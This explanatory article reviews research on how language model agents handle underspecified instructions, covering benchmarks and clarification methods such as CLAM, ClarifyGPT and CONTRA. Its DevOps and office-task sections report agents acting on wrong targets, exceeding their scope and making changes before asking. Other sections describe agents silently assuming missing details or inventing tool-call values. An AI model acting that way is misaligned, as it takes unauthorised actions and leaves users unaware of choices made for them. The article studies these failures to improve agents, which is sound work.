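# How language model agents handle underspecified instructions: going ahead with what is clear and asking about the rest

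## Underspecified instructions and the ways an agent can respond

An underspecified instruction is a request that leaves out information the work depends on. People often write such requests because they are in a hurry, do not know which details will matter, or think the missing detail is too obvious to mention.

Underspecified instructions have become a bigger problem with the spread of language model agents. In an agent, a language model works towards a goal by taking actions, such as running a command, opening a web page or editing a file, and uses each result to choose the next action. Software called a harness gives the model tools, memory and a way to reach the user. A chatbot answers one message at a time, so a user who gets an odd answer can rephrase within seconds. An agent may take dozens or hundreds of steps before anybody looks at the result, and the later steps build on the earlier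 ones. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that spends thirty actions on a table for a quarterly report before it finds that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters, when one question at step two would have prevented the wasted work.

An agent that always asks is a poor assistant too. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, a benchmark of underspecified agent tasks, list three drawbacks of asking: questions interrupt the user, delay the work until the user replies, and reduce the user's trust if there are too many.

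Research on the problem began with question answering. AmbigQA, a 2020 task, required systems to find every plausible answer to an ambiguous question and rewrite the question to fit each one. *CLAM* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2022) studied asking the user instead. It found that models of the time, given a question like "When did he land on the moon?", rarely asked who "he" was and simply answered one reading, even though suitable prompting could get the same models to recognise the ambiguity. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) added 5,653 ambiguous questions, each with a clarifying question whose answer would identify the reading the user had in mind. Later benchmarks, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) review in *AM-Bench*, test single tool calls and whole workflows in which an agent acts on files and applications. Listing every plausible answer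 is a decent way to handle an ambiguous trivia question, but a user who asks an agent to install a checkout page wants only one version.

### A daily sales report with no time zone

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, describe a coding agent whose task is to build a daily sales report. Nobody has said which time zone defines a business day. This hardly matters for a company with one shop, but it can change the report for a company that sells in both Los Angeles and New York. A purchase at 11 p.m. on Monday in Los Angeles happens at 2 a.m. on Tuesday in New York, so the choice of time zone determines which day the sale is counted under. The time zone is an open point, a detail that the instruction leaves undecided.

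Instructions leave points open through ambiguity or missing information. An ambiguous request has two or more reasonable readings that lead to different results. "Group the sales by local day" is ambiguous because "local" could refer to the shop, the customer or head office. "Build a daily sales report" is missing information because it leaves out the time zone. The distinction is not sharp, since "daily" could also be called ambiguous, and researchers use the terms differently. Pu and colleagues use "underspecification" only for missing information and treat ambiguity separately, while Huang and colleagues use it for both. The wider sense is more useful because the agent has the same options in either case.

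Whether an instruction is underspecified depends on its context as well as its wording. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) treats ambiguity as a property of language, and underspecification as a lack of information in the request and its context taken together. For example, a request for a sales report that doesn't name a time zone is still complete if the project's settings file puts all reports on New York time, but is otherwise incomplete. An agent that reads only the instruction cannot tell whether the project specifies a time zone.

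### Five responses

The agent with the sales report can do any of the following.

- Look the answer up. The agent searches the project for signs of how the company counts its days: a time-zone setting, last year's report, a test with a sale close to midnight. The search takes time and may turn up nothing, but if it works the user never has to hear about the problem.
- Ask. The agent sends the user a clarifying question, for example whether a business day should follow New York time or each shop's own clock.
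- Make a stated assumption. The agent picks New York time, finishes the report, and tells the user what it picked so that the user can correct it.
- Make a silent assumption. The agent groups the sales by whatever time the database happens to store, often Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and hands over the report without a word about it.
- Do the independent work first. Independent work means the steps that come out the same whatever the answer turns out to be. The agent can connect to the database, remove duplicate records, match refunds to purchases and lay out the page. Adding up each day's sales has to wait.

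A stated assumption and a silent one can produce the same report, but stating the assumption gives the user a better chance of catching a wrong choice before acting on it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction in a study of deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports with citations. It sorts runs into "Ask", "Assume" and "Unaware", where "Unaware" means that neither the agent's reasoning nor its answer shows any sign that it noticed the gap. "Unaware" was the most common label for each of the three agents tested. Silent assumptions are a slightly broader category, since they also include cases where an agent weighs up time zones in its private reasoning and chooses one without telling the user.

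Independent work only postpones the choice about the missing requirement. In Wang and colleagues' model, a task is complete only when the agent has finished its independent work and a search or a person has supplied the missing requirement. The agent must therefore combine independent work with another response, and combinations are often better than any single response. For example, the agent can send its question at once, continue with the database and page layout, keep searching in the meantime, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer in an old report. In the case Wang and colleagues illustrate, the agent instead paused while its question waited for a person who also had a second agent's question to answer.

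Another useful combination is for the agent to write the report with the time zone as a single setting, run it on New York time, tell the user so, and ask whether that is right. If it isn't, the user can correct it in one line and the agent has very little to redo.

*ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a framework from Meta for describing what agents should be able to do, also ranks a mixed approach highest. On its scale, an agent first learns to detect that an instruction lacks something, then to hold a full conversation until the goal is complete. At the top tier, the agent can start from an instruction that is not yet fully clear and ask when the need arises. The scale is a design proposal with no measurements behind it. The order has a good practical reason, though, because some gaps only appear once work has begun, and a conversation at the outset would not reliably cover them.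 In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent runs into a deprecated library halfway through and asks which library the user would like instead.

### Four kinds of missing information

To find out what information instructions tend to lack, Pu and colleagues studied agents' failures on 33 office tasks in a simulated software company. They identified four kinds of missing information that had caused failures, and other researchers have since used these categories.

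| Kind | What the agent does not know | Example from Pu and colleagues | In the sales report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | "Write the summary": of what, for whom, how long? | Does the user want a spreadsheet or a web page? |
| Constraint | The rules, thresholds or methods to follow | "List top customers": by revenue or by number? | Do refunded orders count as sales? |
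| Input | Which data, file or system to use | "Use the latest dataset": which one, and where is it? | Which of two sales databases is the right one? |
| Context | Background such as jargon, business rules and conventions | "Send the report to the team": which team, by e-mail or chat? | Which time zone defines a business day? |

The time zone fits best under context, the category Pu and colleagues use for an organisation's own rules and unwritten conventions, such as date formats. It could also fall under constraint, which in their scheme includes time ranges and periods.

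The label matters a good deal when comparing studies, because they use the same word for different things, though it makes little difference for a single task. Huang and colleagues use three kinds and count inputs as context. By "constraint" they mean what the agent may do: permitted actions, rules on access and approval, and things it must leave intact. One paper would count a forgotten definition of "top customers" as a missing constraint, and another would count a forgotten ban on opening a file of passwords as one, but readers can infer little about one from a finding about the other.

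Both schemes describe details that researchers removed from complete instructions, whereas Wen and colleagues started from details that users had left out themselves. Three junior researchers put their own questions to a deep research agent over two weeks, rewording a question whenever the answer disappointed them. In 176 of 203 pairs of first and final wordings, the final wording added information. Of those 176 first wordings, 45% left out the scope of the question (a period, a place, a population), 37% lacked a precise technical term and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, with some overlap. Three people in engineering and computing fields are a small sample, but the finding suggests that ordinary users leave out the scope of a question more often than they leave out what kind of answer they want.

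### Three consequences

A gap in an instruction can make the task fail, lead to a valid result that the user did not intend, or do no harm. The wording of the instruction often does not show which will happen, so Pu and colleagues test this experimentally. They remove a detail, run an agent on the shortened instruction several times, and check how each run ends. If every run fails, they call the gap outcome-critical. If some runs succeed but the runs end in different states, they call it divergent. If all runs end in the same successful state, they call it benign.

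A missing detail can make a task fail. In one of Wen and colleagues' payroll tasks, an agent that isn't given the name of the attendance file may use the wrong file and miscalculate every wage. Other omissions are harmless. Wen and colleagues deleted the words about severity from a question about how the drug methotrexate works in "moderate-to-severe" atopic dermatitis, a form of eczema. The agent discussed severe cases anyway, and its answer still received full marks.

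Wen and colleagues' example of an unintended result is more worrying. The full question asked about inhaled tranexamic acid as a treatment for bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the question left out the operation, the agent shifted its answer towards patients who cough up blood from the lungs. Its score for covering what the original question called for fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The answer was still a coherent account of the drug, so a reader would have had no warning. Across the whole experiment, they found no significant drop in how well the citations supported the claims.

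A sales report that used UTC would also be wrong in a way that is easy to miss. The program would run without errors and include every sale, but in winter it would count New York sales made after 7 p.m. toward the next day. The user might not find out until someone compared the report's total for Monday with the cash register's.

These plain descriptions match the experimental labels only loosely. Gulati and colleagues describe "divergent" output as valid but unintended, whereas Pu and colleagues test whether the runs differ from one another. An agent that chose UTC every time would fail the check every time, so the gap would count as outcome-critical. The case might even be dropped from the benchmark. When all runs agree and a judging model classifies them as following the shortened instruction, Pu and colleagues label the case a new task and discard it. Their example is a request for users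 aged 18 to 34 that becomes a request for all users. In one batch, they discarded 18 of 233 candidates for this reason. The rule is fair for a test, since the agent did as it was told, but it makes the share of divergent cases a poor measure of how often people receive a good report that they did not want.

### Simulated users and success rates

Most experiments use a simulated user instead of a person to answer the agent's questions. The simulated user is a language model that has the full instruction, as in Kuhn and colleagues' 2022 work. The one Pu and colleagues use answers only questions about the removed details and leaves everything else to the agent's judgement. Experiments usually report either a success rate, the share of runs that pass the task's checks, or pass@3, the share of tasks on which at least one of three runs passes. Pass@3 is more generous because an agent that guesses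 can fail twice and still get credit for the task.

Such choices even affect whether ambiguity or missing information does more damage. Huang and colleagues took 48 tasks, made an ambiguous and an incomplete version of each for three kinds of information (goal, context and constraints), and ran them all on 20 pairings of model and harness. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with full instructions, in 25.0% when the goal was ambiguous and in 12.5% when it was missing. Missing information was also worse than ambiguity for context (19.4% against 27.8%) and for constraints (0% against 33.7%). When the instruction left the constraints out, every run that finished the task broke them. Pu and colleagues found the reverse with a single model in their simulated company, where pass@3 was 29.6% when they deleted a detail and 19.2% when they replaced it with something vague. They suggest that agents tend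 to guess confidently at a phrase like "the file", while a missing detail may lead them to notice the gap.

Part of the disagreement may come from the scoring. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, nobody replied to the agents, so a run that stopped to ask a sensible question usually counted as a failure. To estimate how much replies would have helped, the researchers gave each run that asked a question the same agent's average result on the same task with full instructions. The success rate with a missing goal then rose to 36.6%, above the 31.6% for an ambiguous goal. Missing context or constraints still did more harm than ambiguous ones.

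## How often agents guess, and what it costs

Most experiments find that language models tend to fill gaps in an instruction without asking. Under ordinary prompts, models ask for an essential missing detail in anywhere from none to about three quarters of runs, depending on the model and the task. The harm from a wrong guess can range from a wrong answer to a trivia question to a website going down because the agent deleted the wrong server.

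### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

A model that answers an ambiguous question may have missed the ambiguity, or noticed it and answered anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tried to separate these explanations. They took 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, whose annotators had marked 575 as ambiguous and 425 as clear. They illustrate one kind of ambiguity with "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. They gave each question to ten models under two prompts, one asking for an answer and the other asking whether the question was ambiguous. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, recorded which responses to the first prompt contained a clarifying question, including those that also gave an answer.

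The table shows the lowest and highest rates in each model family when the models had only the question to go on.

| Model family | Ambiguous questions labelled ambiguous | Clear questions labelled ambiguous | Ambiguous questions that the model asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (six models, GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1) | 15.0–80.3% | 5.9–61.9% | 0.2–0.7% |
| Claude 3.5 (Haiku and Sonnet) | 54.8–68.7% | 30.4–61.6% | 2.3–4.9% |
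| Qwen2.5 (7B and 14B) | 68.0–69.7% | 63.3–68.2% | 0.3–1.9% |

The gap between labelling and asking is enormous. GPT-4o labelled 80.3% of the ambiguous questions correctly and asked about 0.5% of them.

The "knowing" in the paper's title is less well supported. Qwen2.5-14B called 69.7% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but it also called 68.2% of the clear ones ambiguous, so its labels barely distinguished the two. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better, each with a gap of about 24 percentage points. Some of the apparent knowledge is therefore a readiness to say "ambiguous" once a prompt raises the possibility. If GPT-4.1 asked the user about every question it labelled ambiguous, it would also ask about roughly half of the clear ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that asked most often, asked about clear questions slightly more often (5.4%) than about ambiguous ones (4.9%).

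Giving the models Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer. Haiku's rate on ambiguous questions halved to 2.4%, and Sonnet's fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. Su and Cardie suggest that the models took the passages as a cue that the question was answerable. This is a bad sign for agents, which usually search before they reply. A search may find a good answer to one reading of a request without showing which reading the user meant.

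The experiment is limited as evidence about current agents because all ten models are old and the first prompt asked them to answer the question directly, which made a clarifying question an odd response. The results show that a model can label a question ambiguous and still answer it without comment, but they are weaker evidence of how an agent behaves when it has tools and a user who expects to hear from it.

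### Unnoticed gaps and stated assumptions in research reports

Wen and colleagues tested agents that have tools. They shortened complete research questions from three benchmarks and did not warn the agents that anything might be missing. A language model then sorted the runs into the three classes, and its labels agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 192 responses. In an "Ask" run, the agent stopped and asked the user a question. In an "Assume" run, it acknowledged the gap, stated the interpretation it would use and wrote the full report. All other runs were classed as "Unaware".

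These rates are for the least detailed version of each question, in which the researchers removed or blurred the scope, the technical terms and the user's preferences all at once. The ranges cover the three benchmarks.

| Agent | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu (8 billion parameters) | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
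| Tongyi DeepResearch (30 billion parameters) | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

GPT-5.4 asked far more often than the two smaller agents, but mainly when the question was missing almost all of its detail. When only the scope was missing, it asked in 1.7% of runs on one benchmark and in none on the other two. Junior researchers in the same study left scope out of their own questions more often than any other detail, so these low rates are probably closer to how often GPT-5.4 would ask in ordinary use.

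DR Tulu's low rate of asking may reflect the product it was built for more than a failure to notice missing information. Its public demonstration takes one question and returns one report, with no way for the user to reply, so a question would have ended the job. On one of the three benchmarks, DR Tulu stated an assumption in about half of its runs (the "Assume" column), which suggests that it noticed some of the gaps.

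In three of the four conditions, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports from agents that did not notice a gap. This does not show that stating the assumption made the reports worse. Agents probably notice a gap more readily when it is large, as Wen and colleagues point out, and a large gap hurts the report whatever the agent says about it. The scores are also based on comparing each report with the complete question, so they don't account for the user's chance to correct a wrong assumption.

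### Invented details in tool calls

Guessing is easier to see when agents use tools, because a tool call has slots the agent must fill. A weather service needs a location, so if the user asks only "How is today's weather", the agent has to find out the location or make one up. *Learning to Ask* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found that models tended to make up such values, and attributed this to models learning by predicting the next piece of text.

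The researchers had ten volunteers write 1,000 instructions for 100 real tools. Of the faulty instructions, 56.0% lacked essential information, such as the time for an alarm. Another 17.3% contained an error, 15.3% asked for something the tools could not do, and 11.3% referred to something ambiguous, such as a film title with several versions. The researchers then introduced these faults into 200 sound instructions to make a benchmark called Noisy ToolBench. In the benchmark, a program plays the user. It gives a prepared answer if the agent's question resembles the expected one, and otherwise apologises and gives no information.

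With a standard prompt to reason step by step, GPT-4 asked the expected question for 74% of the instructions that lacked information, GPT-4o for 52%, Claude 3.5 Haiku for 24%, DeepSeek-R1 for 10% and OpenAI's o3-mini for none. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini asked least often even though they are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

The o3-mini result also gives a rough measure of how often a guess is right. The model asked none of the expected questions, but it made the correct tool calls for 16% of the instructions that lacked information. Some of those successes may have come from sensible inference.

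Wang, Shi and colleagues then tried a prompt called Ask-when-Needed. Before each tool call, the agent compares the instruction with the tool's documentation to check whether it has every value the tool requires. If something is missing or looks wrong, the agent must ask the user and wait for the answer before making the call. If the tools cannot do the job, it must say so. The prompt includes worked examples of each of these problems.

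Once the prompt made it check, o3-mini went from never asking to asking the expected question 78% of the time, so it was evidently able to work out what to ask. The share of tasks it completed rose from 16% to 52%. GPT-4o went from asking 52% of the time to 90%, but its completion rate rose only from 34% to 36%. It often failed at a later step, after it had obtained the missing detail.

A prompt like this could also annoy users by making agents ask needless questions. On 200 clear instructions, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 54% to 51% with the prompt, while the other three models tested did as well as before or slightly better, but these figures don't count needless questions. On the instructions that lacked information, most models asked fewer than one irrelevant or repeated question on average. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged 5.34 when it used the prompt with a method that explores many possible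 sequences of tool calls.

### Wrong targets and excessive actions

Guessing is more dangerous in DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running, where a single command can delete a branch or redirect a site's traffic. A benchmark from July 2026 covers 69 families of DevOps tasks, each worded 32 ways, for 2,208 prompts. The wordings differ in how clearly they state the intent, how precisely they identify the target, and whether the action could do wide or irreversible damage. Within a family, the environment and the correct action stay the same, so any change in the agent's behaviour comes from the wording.

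The benchmark separates two kinds of mistake. An agent acts on the wrong target if it changes something the user did not authorise, such as a neighbouring branch. It exceeds its scope if it enters an area that belongs to somebody else or uses a broader command than the job needs, even if the target is right. When an agent did not act, a language model judged whether it had asked a question, refused, or deferred, meaning it stopped after an analysis, a plan or a trial run.

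| Harness and model | Acted | Wrong target | Exceeded scope | Asked | Refused | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 15.8% | 26.0% | 38.3% | 2.2% | 10.4% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 20.3% | 31.0% | 10.5% | 2.5% | 25.7% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 31.8% | 44.4% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 13.1% | 24.9% | 44.5% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
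| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 24.3% | 31.4% | 31.8% | 0.2% | 18.6% |

All percentages are shares of all runs, including some that ended with neither an action nor an informative message. Most runs that acted on the wrong target also exceeded their scope.

In the headline result, 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted crossed at least one boundary. As a share of all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. The first range helps a user judge how far to trust an action the agent has already taken, and the second measures how often a request leads to a crossed boundary. Neither shows how often this happens in ordinary use, because the benchmark's designers chose the mix of clear and vague wordings.

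Unspecified targets caused most of the harm. As instructions went from naming the target exactly to leaving it open, the share of actions that were correct and within bounds fell from 67.9% to 8.6%, and the share that hit the wrong target rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Vague statements of intent caused less harm, probably because an agent can often infer the action when there is only one possible target. Even when the target was named exactly, 31.4% of actions exceeded their bounds, so better instructions would not have prevented every mistake.

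The agents acted almost as often when the possible damage was wide or irreversible (64.0% of runs) as when it was limited (65.5%). They asked more often when the target was less certain. An uncertain target suggests an obvious question, such as which of three branches the user means, but a warning of wide damage does not point to any particular missing fact.

This is poor evidence about the strongest agents, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models. Every run also used a fully autonomous mode in which no person approved commands. In an ordinary set-up, a person would catch some of these mistakes at the approval step. The results do not suggest a simple relation between skill and restraint. DeepSeek-v4 had the highest share of correct actions over all runs, 36.8%, but it also had the highest shares of both mistakes because it acted much more often than the others.

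### Larger models that had instructions to ask

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a better idea of how larger models behave. It tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on office tasks with e-mail, calendars and support tickets. In 45 of the 201 tasks, the request could refer to more than one thing. For instance, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" e-mail when Alice has sent two messages with that subject. The agents could see both messages, and their system prompt included an instruction to ask a short question instead of guessing whenever a request was ambiguous.

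The models still acted before asking in 38.8% of the ambiguous runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so least often, in 20.0%, followed by GPT-5.4 in 26.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 31.1%, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so most often, in 62.2%. Each model attempted each task only once, so Gemini's lead over GPT-5.4 amounts to three tasks and may be luck. The gap between Gemini and DeepSeek, 9 tasks against 28, is much less likely to be.

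Whether agents acted too soon depended at least as much on the situation as on the model. They did so in 10.6% of the ambiguous runs when the item stood alone, and in 76.1% when it belonged to a thread, a recurring series of meetings or a group of linked tickets. The second figure comes from only eight tasks, but it makes sense, because an agent can mistake two messages in one thread for a single item more easily than two unrelated messages.

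Any change an agent makes before asking a question counts as a violation, even if the agent picked the right e-mail. Starting with work that doesn't depend on the answer would also count as a violation, but this probably made little difference because the published examples ask for single actions. The figures therefore measure how often agents made unauthorised choices, which is higher than the share of users who would have received the wrong result.

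*SWE-Journey* (2026), which tests coding assistants over many turns, also finds large differences between recent models. Most asked for the user's input in fewer than 20% of turns. Claude Opus 5 asked often, which helped it work out what the user wanted and pass more tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes started coding without asking, even when prompted to ask. A low rate does not prove that a model guesses, since many turns need no question. The link between asking and passing tests is better evidence that assistants missed something by asking less.

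How often an agent asks depends on its harness as well as its model. Huang and colleagues found that the rate of questions differed more between harnesses than between models. The DevOps results are mixed. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked often in both harnesses, but Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, as in OpenCode. The benchmark's designers suspect that Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user, but they did not test this.

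So larger models also assume too much. They ignore ambiguity less often than DeepSeek V3.2 or the small research agents, but they still do it when plainly told to ask.

### Harmless guesses and expensive ones

Not every guess is a mistake. Wen and colleagues found that leaving out the user's preferences about the answer, such as its format or the comparisons it should include, made no statistically significant difference in five of nine combinations of agent and benchmark. In one case, the researchers replaced "sodium hydroxide" with "a base" and "zeolite" with "a mineral adsorbent" in a question about purifying biogas. DR Tulu still discussed the original materials, along with several others, and its score rose from 0.59 to 0.84. The increase in a single example could easily be noise, but the answer shows that an agent can sometimes recover a missing term from the rest of the question.

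In a question about the nets that the fungus *Duddingtonia flagrans* uses to trap worms, the researchers replaced the species name with "a fungus". The agent then covered two different groups of fungi, and its score dropped from 0.75 to 0.25. Across all the questions, removing every kind of detail at once cut the average score by between 26% and 65%, depending on the agent and the benchmark.

The kind of missing information also affects who bears the consequences of a guess. Huang and colleagues compared runs with full instructions to runs with deficient ones, averaging the results for the ambiguous and missing versions of each kind of information.

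- Unclear goals reduced the share of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points. Some of those runs had stopped to ask, and nobody replied.
- Unclear context used about 66,600 more tokens per run, the units of text that models process and providers charge for, without raising the success rate. The agents may have spent them on finding and comparing possible data sources.
- Unclear constraints barely affected completion, which fell by 2.1 points, but the share of runs that obeyed the task's rules fell by 73.0 points.

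The third problem is the hardest for a user to detect, because the agent still delivers finished work. The 73-point fall is hard to interpret, though, because the evaluation held agents to rules that the shortened instructions no longer stated. A careful agent should leave a file of passwords alone without being told, but it cannot obey a task-specific restriction that it has no way to discover. The fall reflects both poor judgement and missing information, and the total does not separate them.

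Most of these studies also use instructions in which researchers deliberately left gaps. Su and Cardie used questions that were already ambiguous when users wrote them, but those were factual questions, not tasks for an agent. The studies show what models do when a gap exists, not how often agents encounter one that matters in everyday use, so nobody can convert their percentages into an everyday failure rate. A fair count of over-assuming would also leave out guesses that changed nothing, such as silently choosing the local time zone for a company with one shop.

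## Detecting what an instruction leaves out

An agent has to notice that a detail is missing before it can ask about it or tell the user what it assumed. Researchers have tried asking the model whether a request is clear, sampling several solutions to see where they differ, and having a separate agent look for gaps. These methods require anywhere from one extra model call to dozens. In a direct comparison on programming tasks, agents using any of these methods asked about fewer than half of the missing details.

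### Asking the model whether a request is clear

Kuhn and colleagues built an early version of the simplest check in 2022. Their method, CLAM (short for "clarify if ambiguous"), has four steps.

1. A prompt gives the model several example questions with labels. "Where is the multinational corporation based?" has the label "ambiguous: true", for instance. The user's question comes last, without a label.
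2. The method reads off how probable the model considers "True" as the next word, and uses this as a score for ambiguity.
3. If the score is low, the model answers at once. If it is high, the model writes a clarifying question.
4. After the user replies, the model answers the original question with the whole exchange in view.

The researchers tested CLAM on 200 trivia questions and a vague version of each, which they made by replacing a name with a pronoun or a specific term with a general one. A GPT-3 model answered 34.3% of the combined set correctly by default and 54.8% with CLAM. Always asking the user to clarify did almost as well, at 53.5%, but it meant asking even when the question was clear. When a correct answer after a needless question earned only 0.8 of a point, the score for always asking fell to 48.3% and CLAM's to 54.4%.

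CLAM adds only one short model call for a clear question and two for an ambiguous one. However, the gaps in this test were easy to spot, since a question about where "she" was born looks incomplete. Kuhn and colleagues preferred their own questions to AmbigQA's partly because many ambiguities in AmbigQA only become apparent after reading Wikipedia. Su and Cardie found that some models label AmbigQA's clear questions ambiguous nearly as often as its ambiguous ones. The instruction "Build a daily sales report" is closer to an AmbigQA question, because nothing in the sentence looks unfinished.

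In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models by deleting details from 419 programming puzzles, leaving one to three gaps in each. They also wrote down the question that would recover each detail. The prompt told the model to ask one question if it found an ambiguity and otherwise to write the code. The best model found the gap in 30% of the puzzles that had only one. For puzzles with two gaps, the best result for finding both was 8%.

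Models noticed some gaps much more readily than others. Three of the five models asked about every missing rounding rule and two thirds of the missing units. No model asked about more than 12.5% of missing comparison rules, such as how to break a tie, or 16.7% of missing details about what belongs in a collection. Some of these categories probably contain only a few cases, so the exact rates are unreliable. The pattern still makes sense, because a missing unit is easy to notice, whereas a model has to work out how the program will behave before it can see that two items might tie. For the sales report, a model would probably ask about the currency sooner than about refunded orders.

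Extended reasoning did not make up for this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.29 questions per puzzle without it and 0.24 with it. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a more specific prompt that separates the agent's confidence in its next action from its uncertainty about the request, and reports better results than earlier methods. The separation makes sense because an agent can be certain how to group sales by UTC day without knowing whether the user wants that.

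### Comparing sampled programs

Another approach is to compare the behavior of several programs a model writes for the same instruction, instead of relying on what the model says about the instruction. The programs should behave alike if the instruction is clear, even if their code differs, but the model may fill in a missing detail differently from one program to the next. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) found that ambiguous requirements made a model's programs less consistent with one another, and recommends treating large differences as a warning.

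Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, turned this idea into a procedure.

1. A language model writes some test inputs. Ordinary code then produces many more through small changes, such as adding one to a number or removing an item from a list.
2. The model writes several programs for the same instruction, at a setting that makes its output more varied.
3. The system runs every program on the same inputs. If all the outputs match, it treats the instruction as clear and returns one of the programs.
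4. If the outputs differ, the system groups the programs by output and gives the model one from each group. The model works out what caused the difference and writes clarifying questions.
5. The system adds the user's answers to the instruction, and the model writes the final program.

The check flagged 140 of 427 short Python tasks. Ten people answered its questions, an average of 2.85 per flagged task, and GPT-4's success rate across all the tasks rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. GPT-Engineer, a tool that asked about every task, reached 73.8%. GPT-4's gain was almost as large on a version with about 100 tests per task, from 51.5% to 60.2%. The participants inferred the intended behaviour from test cases, so they may have given more exact answers than ordinary users would. The success rates measure the finished programs, so they don't show how many of the 140 instructions were really ambiguous.

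In the sales report example, disagreement among programs can show the agent what to ask. Suppose the agent samples ten programs, and seven group sales by UTC day while three use the shop's local day. A test sale at noon in Los Angeles has the same date in UTC, so all ten programs agree and the test doesn't reveal that the time zone is unspecified. A sale there at 11 p.m. on Monday falls on Tuesday in UTC, so seven programs count it under Tuesday and three under Monday. The only relevant difference between the two groups is how they turn a timestamp into a date, so the agent can ask whether a business day should follow UTC or each shop's local time.

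Entropy measures how evenly the programs divide. If a share *p* of the programs falls into each group, the entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the groups. Here it is

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88 bits.

If ten programs all agree, the entropy is 0. A nine-to-one split has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and an even split has 1 bit, the maximum for two groups. A question is most useful for narrowing down the candidates when it splits them evenly, because either answer rules out half of them.

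However, the entropy describes only the programs. If seven out of ten programs use UTC, that does not mean there is a 70% chance that the user wants it, and a shopkeeper would more likely want local time. Entropy also doesn't measure how much harm a wrong choice would do.

### Comparing configurations without running them

Unlike running ten versions of a sales report, running ten versions of a company's cloud infrastructure could create real servers and databases, cost money and be hard to undo. Engineers describe such infrastructure in configuration files, a practice known as infrastructure as code, and a tool such as Terraform then builds what the files describe. Terraform can do a dry run first, but this mainly catches technical errors. In *Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis* (Yang, Gruizenga and colleagues, 2026), about 90% of the generated configurations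 passed Terraform's checks whether or not they matched what the user wanted.

The system therefore compares the contents of the configurations. A model writes several candidate configurations, and the system breaks each one into its resources (such as databases), the connections between them, and their settings. It ranks the differences between candidates by entropy, dropping those on which nearly all candidates agree. It alternates between resources, connections and settings so that the questions aren't all about one category. A language model rewrites the highest-ranked difference as a yes-or-no question, and the system removes every candidate that conflicts with the answer. When fewer than two candidates remain, it generates new ones that fit the answers so far.

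Ranking each difference separately helps when an instruction has several gaps. If the ten sales programs also split five to five on whether to subtract refunds, grouping them by their complete output could produce four groups, and the model would have to separate the effects of refunds and the time zone. Scored separately, refunds get 1 bit and the time zone gets 0.88, so the agent would ask about refunds first.

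Yang and colleagues tested the method on Ambig-IaC, a set of 300 Terraform tasks with deliberately vague requests. One request is a complaint that a database is slow for users in other regions, while the reference solution splits traffic between two copies of the database. A simulated user answered questions based on the reference solution. With 5, 10 or 15 questions, the method produced the solutions closest to the reference in resources and connections. It also best matched the exact resources and settings with 10 or 15 questions, but not with 5.

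A rival method that estimated the information gained from each possible question used four times as many tokens and took eleven times as long per task. Generating many questions and choosing the most typical one gave the worst results overall. The question a model generates most often is evidently not always the one that best separates the candidates.

Every request in Ambig-IaC is ambiguous, and the method keeps asking until it runs out of questions or distinct candidates. The results are good evidence about which questions to ask first, but they do not show that the method would proceed without asking when a request is clear.

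### Checking whether the answer changes the program

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with possible questions and tests whether their answers would change the program. ClarifyGPT works in the opposite order, starting with programs that differ and deriving a question from them.

A model first lists as many questions as it can over several rounds. In each round, it generates some questions with the current list in view and others without it, then merges the duplicates. The process stops when two rounds in a row add no new questions or the system reaches a set limit. For each question, the model writes two plausible answers that differ only on that point.

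Each question then has to pass three checks.

- **Relevance:** The question must concern what the program should do.
- **Resolution:** The instruction must not already contain the answer. To reject a question on this ground, the model has to cite text that supports one answer and rules out the other.
- **Behaviour:** The model writes three programs for each of the two answers, and the system runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs for that answer produce it. The question passes if the two answers lead to different outputs on at least one input.

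"Which time zone defines a business day?" would pass the behaviour check if the inputs included a sale late in the day, but "Should the program sort the sales before adding them up?" would fail because sorting doesn't change the totals.

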